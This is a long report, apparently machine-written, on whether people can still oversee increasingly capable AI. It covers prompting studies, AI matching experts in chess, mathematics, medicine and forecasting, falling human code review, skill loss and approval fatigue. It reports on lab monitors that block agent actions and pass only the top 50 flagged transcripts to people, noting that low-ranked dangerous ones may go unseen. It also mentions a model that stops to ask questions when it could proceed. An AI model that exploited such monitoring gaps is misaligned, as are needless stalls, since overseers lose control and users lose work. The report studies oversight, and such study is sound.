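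On a scale of 0 to 8, the vague requests averaged 5.67, those with added details 7.50, and those with questions 6.67. Added details helped most in coding, where they raised the average from 4.67 to 7.83. The fuller requests also used fewer tokens overall, because the answers were shorter.

The experiment was small, and one person ran and scored each model. The added details combined the user's purpose with a role and a format, so the results don't show which of them helped. Ghosh also compared different companies' models rather than successive versions, so the results can't show whether such details become more valuable as models improve.

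A larger experiment did compare two generations of models, though they produced images instead of text. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) showed 1,893 people a picture and gave them at least ten attempts to reproduce it with either DALL-E 2 or the more capable DALL-E 3. A prompt for this task mostly describes the picture the user wants, so it is largely a goal instruction.

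People using DALL-E 3 produced closer copies than people using DALL-E 2. To find out why, the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. This produced only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people changing how they wrote prompts once they saw what the new model could do. People at all skill levels benefited from these changes.

A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge, usually to add detail. The rewriting removed 58% of the improvement. GPT-4 received the prompt but not the target picture, so it had no information about which details belonged, and its rewrites could make a vague prompt more specific without bringing it closer to what the user wanted.

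Jahani and colleagues use a simple model to explain how ability and prompting work together. The quality of the result is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

where θ is the AI model's capability, s the user's skill at prompting and x the effort they put in. If each unit of effort costs the user k, the best choice of effort gives a quality of 1 − k/(θs). Suppose k is 0.1, θ is 0.4, and two users have skills of 0.5 and 1. They reach qualities of 0.50 and 0.75. If θ doubles to 0.8, they reach 0.75 and about 0.88, so skill at prompting makes less difference.

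The researchers also conclude that a better model encourages people to put more effort into their prompts. In their equations, this is true only when θs is less than about 2.7 times k. Above that threshold, users do best by writing less, because the model already gets close to what they want. The experiment took place in December 2023, and users of today's image generators may already be above the threshold for simple pictures.

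People can't always state a goal in advance. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, who works at the company, says Fable is the first model where his ability to clarify what he wants limits the quality of the work. If he is too specific, the model follows his instructions even when it should change course. If he is too vague, it falls back on common industry practice, which may not suit the task.

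While editing a launch video with Claude, Shihipar noticed that the picture looked muted. He considered asking for several versions to choose from, but realised he didn't know what good colour correction looked like, so he asked the model to teach him. For other work, he asks for rough designs to react to, or has the model interview him one question at a time. These methods help people discover preferences they couldn't have written in the first prompt.

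Questions also slow the work down. Ghosh's clarifying version averaged almost two exchanges instead of one. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra asks more questions than earlier models and sometimes stops when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on. OpenAI suggests telling the model to finish the work it already has permission to do before asking, so that the user has something concrete to approve. A question is more worthwhile when a wrong guess would be hard to undo, such as an email sent to every customer, than when it would be easy to fix, such as a chart in the wrong colours.

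In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it retired much of the detailed style guidance because more capable models need to use judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. The new version is based on faithfulness to human intent. Within OpenAI's limits and under human oversight, models should serve what people value, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what that is.

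On this view, an instruction is strong evidence of what someone wants, but it may be incomplete. A model that treated the rules in the shirt problem this way would have taken off the last 10%, because the person who wrote them clearly wanted the right price. But this approach is risky when a strange instruction has a good reason behind it. An accountant may tell an agent to enter every payment by hand because an auditor requires it, and an agent that isn't told why might use a faster method. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 recommends giving the reason along with the request, which would tell the agent that the slow method is part of what the accountant wants.

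## Fields in which AI has matched or passed the experts

The value of a supervisor's instructions and checks depends on whether the supervisor or the AI is better at the task. By late 2026, AI had passed experts in some fields and matched them in others, but it still failed at some things that almost anyone can do. Even where the AI is better, a person working with it might do better than the AI alone. Chess players have been testing this for more than twenty years.

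### Chess

In June 2005, the chess computer Hydra played six games against Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world. According to *The Year 2005 in Review*, Hydra won five and drew one. The same month, the PAL/CSS Freestyle tournament let players use computers during their games. Two Hydra machines took part, but ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that both were eliminated early.

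When four entrants remained in the tournament, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer. Four days later, ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) announced that two amateurs with three computers had beaten teams of strong grandmasters. The amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, had US ratings of 1685 and 1398. Without computers, a player rated 1685 would expect to score about 1% against a grandmaster rated 2500. Their advantage must have come mostly from how they used the machines rather than from their own chess judgement.

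Two years later, in 2007, a computer playing alone could beat most human-computer teams, but the best teams could still add something to a machine's play. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, reports that a 32-processor computer playing without human help finished first among 112 participants in the qualifying stage. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that it came sixth in the final, which Vasik Rajlich won playing with his wife Iweta, an international master.

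Correspondence chess provides the most recent evidence. Players have days to consider each move, and the rules allow them to use chess engines, programs that analyse positions. Before engines were strong, the best players won often. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. According to a US Chess forum discussion, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, everyone in the 32nd championship except the last-placed player won at most two games and lost at most two.

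The 33rd championship ran from November 2022 to August 2025 and produced 126 draws and ten wins. Tani (2025) explains in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that all ten wins resulted from the sudden death of one player, the former world champion A. S. Dronov. Ten players shared the title.

The championship results suggest that human judgement stopped making a visible difference at this level some time between 2007 and 2022. If people still added strength, the better ones should have won some games. But good play by both sides may lead to a draw, in which case neither a person nor a better engine could improve the result. No engine played alone in the championship, so the results can't prove that one would also have drawn every game.

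A person who can't improve an engine's moves can still find out how good the engine is. The rules determine who won, so a match of several hundred games will show which of two engines is stronger, even to someone who understands none of the moves.

### Mathematics and computer science

Mathematicians have kept a larger role because a proof contains reasoning they can study. A recent example concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that, for some fixed c above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

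OpenAI released a refutation of the hypothesis by its AI on 26 October 2026. Anthropic also posted one, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reports that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm without human input ten days before OpenAI's release. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis, or a stronger version that is also false, to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments no longer hold, although the problems may still be hard for other reasons.

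OpenAI's proof came with a Lean-checked version, so people could know it was correct without following the argument. The hypothesis is also short and well known, so an expert can easily confirm that Lean checked the right statement. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They could understand and improve a result that nobody in their field had found. They may have used AI for the simpler proofs as well, so the speed doesn't show what people can do unaided.

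Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams similarly simplified a proof by an internal Anthropic model and strengthened its result. Their *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) refutes two other standard assumptions about hard problems. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and the new one takes about n^1.9992.

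For a list of a million numbers, that change in the exponent would save about 1% of the steps, even if the new method had no extra overhead. That matters little to a programmer, but theorists had based many arguments on the belief that no such improvement existed.

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a statement by Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners, accepts that AI can solve major problems but objects to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. It argues that the goal of mathematics is understanding, and that a solution is only a stand-in for that goal. On this view, a correct proof that no one understands leaves much of a mathematician's work undone. Someone who only needs to know whether a cipher is secure can still use the answer.

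Benchmarks are also nearing the limit of the progress they can measure. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and describes this as the most the test can measure. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

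### Medicine

A diagnosis doesn't come with a proof, so a doctor who disagrees with an AI system has to decide whom to believe. Microsoft compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which they had to ask questions and order tests before reaching a diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), from Microsoft AI, gives these results:

| Cases | AI correct | Physicians correct |
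|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The AI makes many errors that a reviewer could catch. If physicians' errors were unrelated to the AI's, they would correctly diagnose 36% of the hard cases it got wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe could then raise accuracy from 83% to about 89% on the hard cases, and from 80% to about 89% on the typical ones.

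A physician who always trusted their own diagnosis over the AI's would do a great deal of harm. When only one of them is right, it would be the AI about nine times in ten on hard cases and about four times in five on typical ones. If people and AI tend to struggle with the same cases, the physician's chances are even worse. To be useful, a reviewer would need some sign that the AI's diagnosis is doubtful in a particular case, such as a test result that doesn't fit.

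The comparison also used generalists, so a specialist might do better on cases in their own field. A simulation provides the facts to whoever asks for them, but in a clinic someone has to notice that a patient is leaving something out, or feel that an abdomen is tender. A physician who supplies this evidence contributes to the diagnosis even if the AI is better at interpreting it.

### Forecasting

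Forecasters on the website Metaculus give probabilities for future events, and the site scores them once the outcomes are known. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in its Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines. No AI had won the contest before. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) and the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describe the rise of these AI systems.

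A contest winner may owe something to luck, so a comparison between groups is better evidence. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead was about as small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. Combining the two teams' forecasts could still beat either team alone, but only if the teams make different mistakes, and a tie in overall scores doesn't show whether they do.

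People can supervise a bot that forecasts better than they do by recording its forecasts and checking them against what happens. If its probabilities have been well calibrated, its forecasts deserve some trust even when its reasoning is hard to assess. However, a record on questions that resolve within three months is weaker evidence about its forecasts for 2050.

### Research judgement

Choosing which research to do is a kind of forecasting, but researchers often never learn whether they chose well, because the rejected project doesn't happen. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models choose between proposals for AI safety research. Because they had no correct answers to check against, they compared the models' choices with those of experienced researchers.

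The team began with 93 proposals written by people for Anthropic's research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested questions that might have led to those proposals, and the team added some of its own. The model then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

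Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the scores from the other pair of researchers, who had not taken part in that discussion. Random choices would agree half the time.

| Preferences compared | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Only those held with strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
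| Only those held with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| As above, with scores at least two points apart, same question | 83% |
| As above, with scores at least two points apart, different questions | 79% |

In most cases, these researchers agreed no more often than chance would predict. The benchmark uses 92 pairs of the kind shown in the last two rows, and no proposal appears in more than ten of them. Estimated human agreement on these 92 pairs is 77%.

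The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, and the weakest model did so in about 41%. There were so few pairs that if all 19 models had guessed at random, there would be about an even chance of at least one reaching 60%. But Fable 5's result probably isn't all luck, because the model improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and showed a similar gain when it scored proposals one at a time.

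The models often focused on how closely a proposal answered its question, although both they and the researchers had instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

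Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the benchmark on three of them in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, although it was one of the two most capable public models at the time. Models have become more capable in general without getting closer to these researchers' preferences.

However, a model can agree with researchers and still be wrong. Suppose all ten researchers believe that a lie-detection method will work on larger models, but it won't. A model that rejects the proposal would lose a point for a correct judgement. To find out who was right, someone would have to carry out both projects and compare the results.

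The recorded discussions help show how far this objection goes. Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise, and experiments could settle many of these. Another 21% came from different views of importance, novelty and the chance of success, or of how to weigh them, which experiments can settle only in part. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal.

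More time would probably have prevented some of the misreadings. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while each model judged alone and used at most a few thousand tokens on a typical judgement. A funder deciding how to spend a year's budget would read more widely and ask the applicants questions. The gap between 77% and 60% therefore comes from quick judgements made under different conditions, and either side might improve with more help.

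Somewhat older models also screened proposals poorly in other experiments. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 machine-learning proposals taken from real papers, with the results removed. The models approved 91.8% of the proposals that reviewers had rated sound, but also 74.0% of those rated unsound. When told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones. If half of all proposals were sound, the stricter instruction would raise the share of sound work among those approved only from about 55% to 65%.

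Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes can also alter a model's assessment of whether an idea is new. A funder that relied on such a model might reject a project because of the wording of the request.

Training can bring models much closer to a field's standards. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on 4,479 summaries of management papers, each labelled with the standing of the journal that published it. They then tested the models on 120 new summaries from four tiers of journal, where guessing would give 25% accuracy. The best trained model reached 59.2%, compared with 41.6% for a majority vote of journal editors and board members and 31.1% for leading models without this training.

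The editors' judgement can still be useful despite their low score, since editors and reviewers produced the labels. The trained model learned from thousands of their past decisions, while about three editors rated each summary. The journals had also seen the methods and results, which Gong and colleagues left out of the summaries. A model trained this way learns which work gets into prestigious journals, so it also learns any tendency those journals have to overlook good ideas.

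### Research with a score

AI does much better at research when results can settle which idea was better. Chen and colleagues had agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults in models, and 28 researchers proposed ideas for seven of them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea that preserved the model's general ability scored above zero.

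Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. The agents' advantage was that they could try so many methods, at about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150 an hour. On tests the agents had never seen, their top methods still beat the untrained models for all ten faults.

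*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) let people learn from their results. Experts and models designed a series of experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. A separate coding agent ran the models' experiments so that programming skill wouldn't decide the outcome. The best model, Opus 5.5, could match the best expert attempts with less than half the computing (an estimated 2.3-fold advantage, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost per run.

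In both experiments, people had already chosen the problem and the measure of success. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that researchers can delegate this kind of work even to AI they don't fully trust, because anyone can check the score, but that they still have to decide which scores are worth raising. Chen and colleagues found that agents needed several benchmarks for each fault, because improving on just one didn't carry over to other tests.

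A similar division appears in political science. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to propose research based on work available in 2025, then compared over 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions much better than the concrete approaches. As with TASTE, a model could lose points for a good idea that nobody else had.

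### Perception

Models still make mistakes that people would notice at once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

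An error rate of 3% matters more when an agent must get many steps right in a row. If the errors are independent, the agent will complete five steps without a mistake about 86% of the time, but 100 steps only about 5% of the time. Kelly and colleagues built their questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the error rate on ordinary easy questions is probably lower. They argue that most benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how badly it can fail.

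Human checks take little effort and are effective for this kind of error, provided that the person sees the original image. A warehouse worker can tell at a glance that a photograph shows four boxes. A worker who sees only the agent's report that five boxes arrived has no more reason to doubt that number than any other.

Such weaknesses can disappear quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules players must work out for themselves. R&D World reports that when the test launched, people could solve every game, while every leading model scored below 1%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved more of its earlier reasoning, so the standard software accounted for part of the remaining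 weakness.

High scores also don't guarantee that a model can do a whole job. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index of general capability.

### What separates the fields

AI has advanced furthest on tasks that a machine can check, such as chess, formal proofs and experiments with a score. Developers can use the same check to reward a model millions of times in training, and people can later use it to decide whether to trust the model's work. People therefore have the best tools for overseeing AI in some of the fields where it has passed them.

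Even among these tasks, people can do more with some outputs than with others. A mathematician can read a proof, find a shorter one and use the idea elsewhere. A chess engine's move may rest on a search through millions of positions, with no short argument for a person to examine or improve. Human understanding still contributes to mathematics after AI finds the result, but it no longer visibly helps a correspondence chess player win.

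Events or later tests often show whether a forecast or diagnosis was right, though neither can be checked mechanically. AI has matched professional forecasters and, on simulated cases, outperformed generalist physicians.

The choice of a research question often can't be checked mechanically or judged by a clear later result. Both models and people look weakest here, and people's opinions agreed only after careful selection. Perception is an exception to the pattern, because people can easily check the answers and models still get some wrong. Models make these errors because they have trouble reading images, not because they lack correct answers to train on.

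Humans may also appear to lead in research judgement partly because of how researchers measure it. In chess or forecasting, a model can score higher than every person, but on a test that defines the right answer as the one experts prefer, the best it can do is agree with them every time.

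## Human review in software teams and AI laboratories

Software teams record every code change, who approved it and what reviewers wrote. These records show whether people still check AI's work when mistakes have real consequences and reviewers can run the code or ask a colleague.

Review can fail because people have too much to read or because they can't judge what they read. A reviewer who can check 20 changes a day but receives 60 has to skip or skim most of them, even if each is easy. Bodkin and colleagues expect lack of time to become a problem well before lack of understanding. There are exceptions, such as the attack on AES, a single result that took researchers nearly a month to confirm. But most AI output is ordinary code, which engineers know how to read.

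### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI, measured by the number of pull requests they merged each month. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

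The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

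| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough estimate of the overall effect. For every 100 pull requests before the change, people commented on 39 and left 11 without human review. Those 100 became 310 afterwards, of which people commented on about 65 and left about 99 without human review, about nine times as many as before.

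The fall in human review looks more like a shortage of time than a loss of ability. He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the goal was announced, the AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and were no less likely to receive a human review. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. However, the company began to approve some pull requests automatically after an AI review, so part of the fall was deliberate.

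The company did not limit its use of AI tools and encouraged employees to experiment with them, so He et al. treat its productivity gain as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

### What the reversion rate can show

When a merged change causes trouble, engineers can *revert* it, which restores the earlier code. The share of pull requests that were reversions declined slightly as review moved to AI. In the first 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-authored change, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

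The number of reversions can rise even when their share is stable. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, there were 1.4 times as many reversions per developer as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold and new features 2.1-fold. Developers may have used AI to clear old bugs or may have been repairing new code. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no records linking each fix to the fault it addressed.

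A reversion also depends on someone noticing a fault, tracing it to a particular change, and deciding to undo that change instead of repairing it. If a change makes a program overcharge some customers by a few cents and nobody notices, the change counts as a success. Less review could even keep the reversion rate low, because fewer people would know the code well enough to spot its faults. He and colleagues warn that their measures do not capture incidents, undiscovered defects, or code that becomes harder to maintain.

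The company may also have lost little by dropping some human reviews. Engineers who approved changes without comment may never have caught many errors, or the AI reviewers may catch the same ones. To find out, the company could randomly select changes that have passed AI review, give engineers enough time to read them properly, and count the faults the engineers find.

Another purpose of review, which reversions don't measure, is to teach colleagues how the changed part of the program works. They may need that knowledge when that part fails.

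### Comments on open-source AI projects

The code and reviews of open-source projects are public, so researchers can compare many teams at once. Bodkin and colleagues analysed 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose by 183%.

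People still reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use, but this gap disappeared in an analysis that gave more weight to repositories with more core contributors.

But the number of comments per 1,000 lines in reviewed pull requests fell from about four in early 2024 to about 1.4 by June 2026 where AI use was detectable (36% of the earlier level) and about 1.8 where it wasn't (46%). If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to 35%. The decline is about what we would expect if people gave the same total attention to much more code.

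Review was weakest for what Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but later reviewed less than 30%. In repositories active throughout the study, the share reviewed fell less, to a median of 40%. Between 3 and 7% of fleet pull requests received a comment on a specific line, compared with 20 to 26% of others. Fleet accounts produced 15.2% of merged pull requests by the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.7%. The researchers identified these accounts by volume alone, so some may submit routine updates that need little review.

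The comment rate is an imperfect measure of attention for several reasons:

- It misses careful reading that produces no comment, conversations outside the review, and general remarks in a review's summary.
- It counts automatically generated files as lines of code, although nobody would normally read them.
- Clearer code may need fewer comments, and an AI reviewer may already have caught the simple mistakes.
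- The researchers could trace AI use in only 17% of pull requests, which is a minimum, so the other group also contains AI-written code.

Bodkin and colleagues treat a fall in comments as a reason to investigate, not as proof that understanding has declined. The rate of human review held up better on these projects than at the company studied by He and colleagues, but in both places people wrote fewer comments relative to the amount of work they received.

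### What the laboratories report

AI laboratories are further along in automating their own work, but outsiders must rely mostly on the companies' figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. Until June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. At the August ratio, a researcher who spent two hours a day checking agents' work would have less than five minutes for each hour an agent ran. This is only a rough guide to how much there is to read, since agents may spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

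Over six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and left out uncertain cases. The company says its people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that intervening doesn't require understanding. A researcher who sees an error message can tell the agent to try again without reading any code.

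Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer now also reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had reached users despite the checks in place at the time, so AI review could add to human review, though it would have missed most of them.

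Anthropic also reports that its staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less often than before. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged each session and counted it as a success if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. The rate would rise if Claude's work improved, but it would also rise if engineers supervised less carefully and the judge missed the same mistakes they did.

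Anthropic also tested the value of human direction. It chose 129 moments when a researcher had led Claude down an unproductive path, and asked models to suggest a next step without seeing what happened later. A judge that could see the outcome preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Mythos Preview could often improve on a poor decision, but a team that always followed a model would also have given up many good decisions.

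Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal research work. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 adds in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the share was below 1% in February, and that in August Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation.

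A person still supervises the work that Claude leads, but Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic's definition doesn't require the person to understand the work. Someone who reads Claude's summary, asks for one change and approves the result would satisfy the definition.

Automated systems also do most of the checking of agents' actions. In August, according to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents. Its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for review and passes the 50 most urgent to people. It may choose those 50 well, but people will probably never see a dangerous transcript that it ranks too low.

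An outside assessment can test such figures, but readers may not see the evidence. METR, a research organisation, had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that its researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain about how to interpret it.

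Some employees describe losing touch with the work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that he barely looks at raw code and that his colleagues are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of research done by models. Another OpenAI researcher, known as roon, writes that people now have to ask a second copy of the model to read the first one's output, though a model generation or so ago they still read the code themselves. An unnamed employee quoted by Anthropic describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

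These remarks are three people's testimony and can't show how common the experience is. Selsam was writing a personal statement about AI risk, and Anthropic selected its employee's remark for publication. However, the remarks address whether the people in charge still understand the work, which the companies' statistics don't measure.

### Losing the skill to check

Too much output can eventually make work harder to judge, because an engineer who stops reading part of a program gradually forgets how it works and may then be unable to assess a change to it.

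Lisanne Bainbridge described a general version of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As automation takes over ordinary work, people lose the practice they need for the rare occasions when it fails. A ship's officer who steers only when the autopilot breaks down may have to do it in a storm, with little recent experience. The officer may also lack *situation awareness*, an up-to-date understanding of what is happening, because the autopilot has been responding to the wind and currents.

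In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people who use AI to learn a skill learn less. They randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code) with or without AI help. The library was for asynchronous programs, which can do other work while they wait. Participants then took a quiz without AI, mostly on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts.

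Anthropic reports in its summary of the trial that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code by hand. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01), at about 0.74 standard deviations. It was largest on questions about debugging, which requires finding out when code is wrong and why. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

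How people used the AI may also matter. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the lowest scores were among participants who delegated the work to it, but cautions that this comparison is only descriptive. The researchers randomly assigned access to AI, not the way people used it, so those who delegated may already have differed from the others.

The trial gives good evidence that AI can interfere with learning, but it was small, covered one library, and didn't test whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have. Not every lost skill matters. Most programmers can't read the machine code their tools produce, and they rarely need to because those tools are so reliable. Debugging skills still matter as long as people are responsible for finding an AI system's mistakes.

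### Approval fatigue

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". One reason is *approval fatigue*. If an agent asks permission before every command, someone who has approved 40 harmless commands may approve the 41st without reading it. The paper also cites research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

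The evidence for Mitchell and colleagues' broad claim is indirect. Shen and Tamkin tested people who used AI to learn a software library, not people who spent months approving an agent's actions. Much of the other evidence concerns earlier automation or comes from self-reports. One objection is that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that users have to follow and authorise as it works. Only longer studies could show how far people who supervise agents adapt.

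Fatigue could also affect later models. If developers train an agent on tired users' approvals, they may reward it for writing confident plans that are easy to skim.

Mitchell and colleagues propose asking people for fewer approvals and giving them more support with each one. An agent could do low-risk work without permission, then present related changes together so the reviewer can see how they fit. Software could check anything that doesn't require judgement. For important decisions, the agent could offer alternatives or ask what assumption the approval depends on. Organisations could also rotate reviewers, separate them from people who benefit from approval, plant known errors, and have staff regularly do the work without AI.

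They compiled most of these ideas from research on automation and human-computer interaction, and call for studies of how well they work with AI agents. Existing results are mixed. For example, one proposal is for people to record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, but this didn't make participants in the heart-sound experiment more accurate. Grouping approvals is also risky because a reviewer can approve a batch of ten changes as carelessly as a single one. An organisation can let an agent act alone on low-risk work only if it can tell in advance which work is low-risk.

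### Requiring people to understand

Another approach is to make understanding the code a condition of approval. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) examined 118 open-source policies on AI and found that 88 require human oversight of contributions. The usual reason is that contributors should review, understand, and be able to explain their code.

LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, is especially strict. Contributors must read all AI-generated code before asking others to review it, and must answer questions about it without going back to the AI. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) argues that this is more demanding than the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems but not that they demonstrate understanding. These rules show that projects are willing to ask contributors to understand AI-generated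 code, but not that contributors follow the rules.

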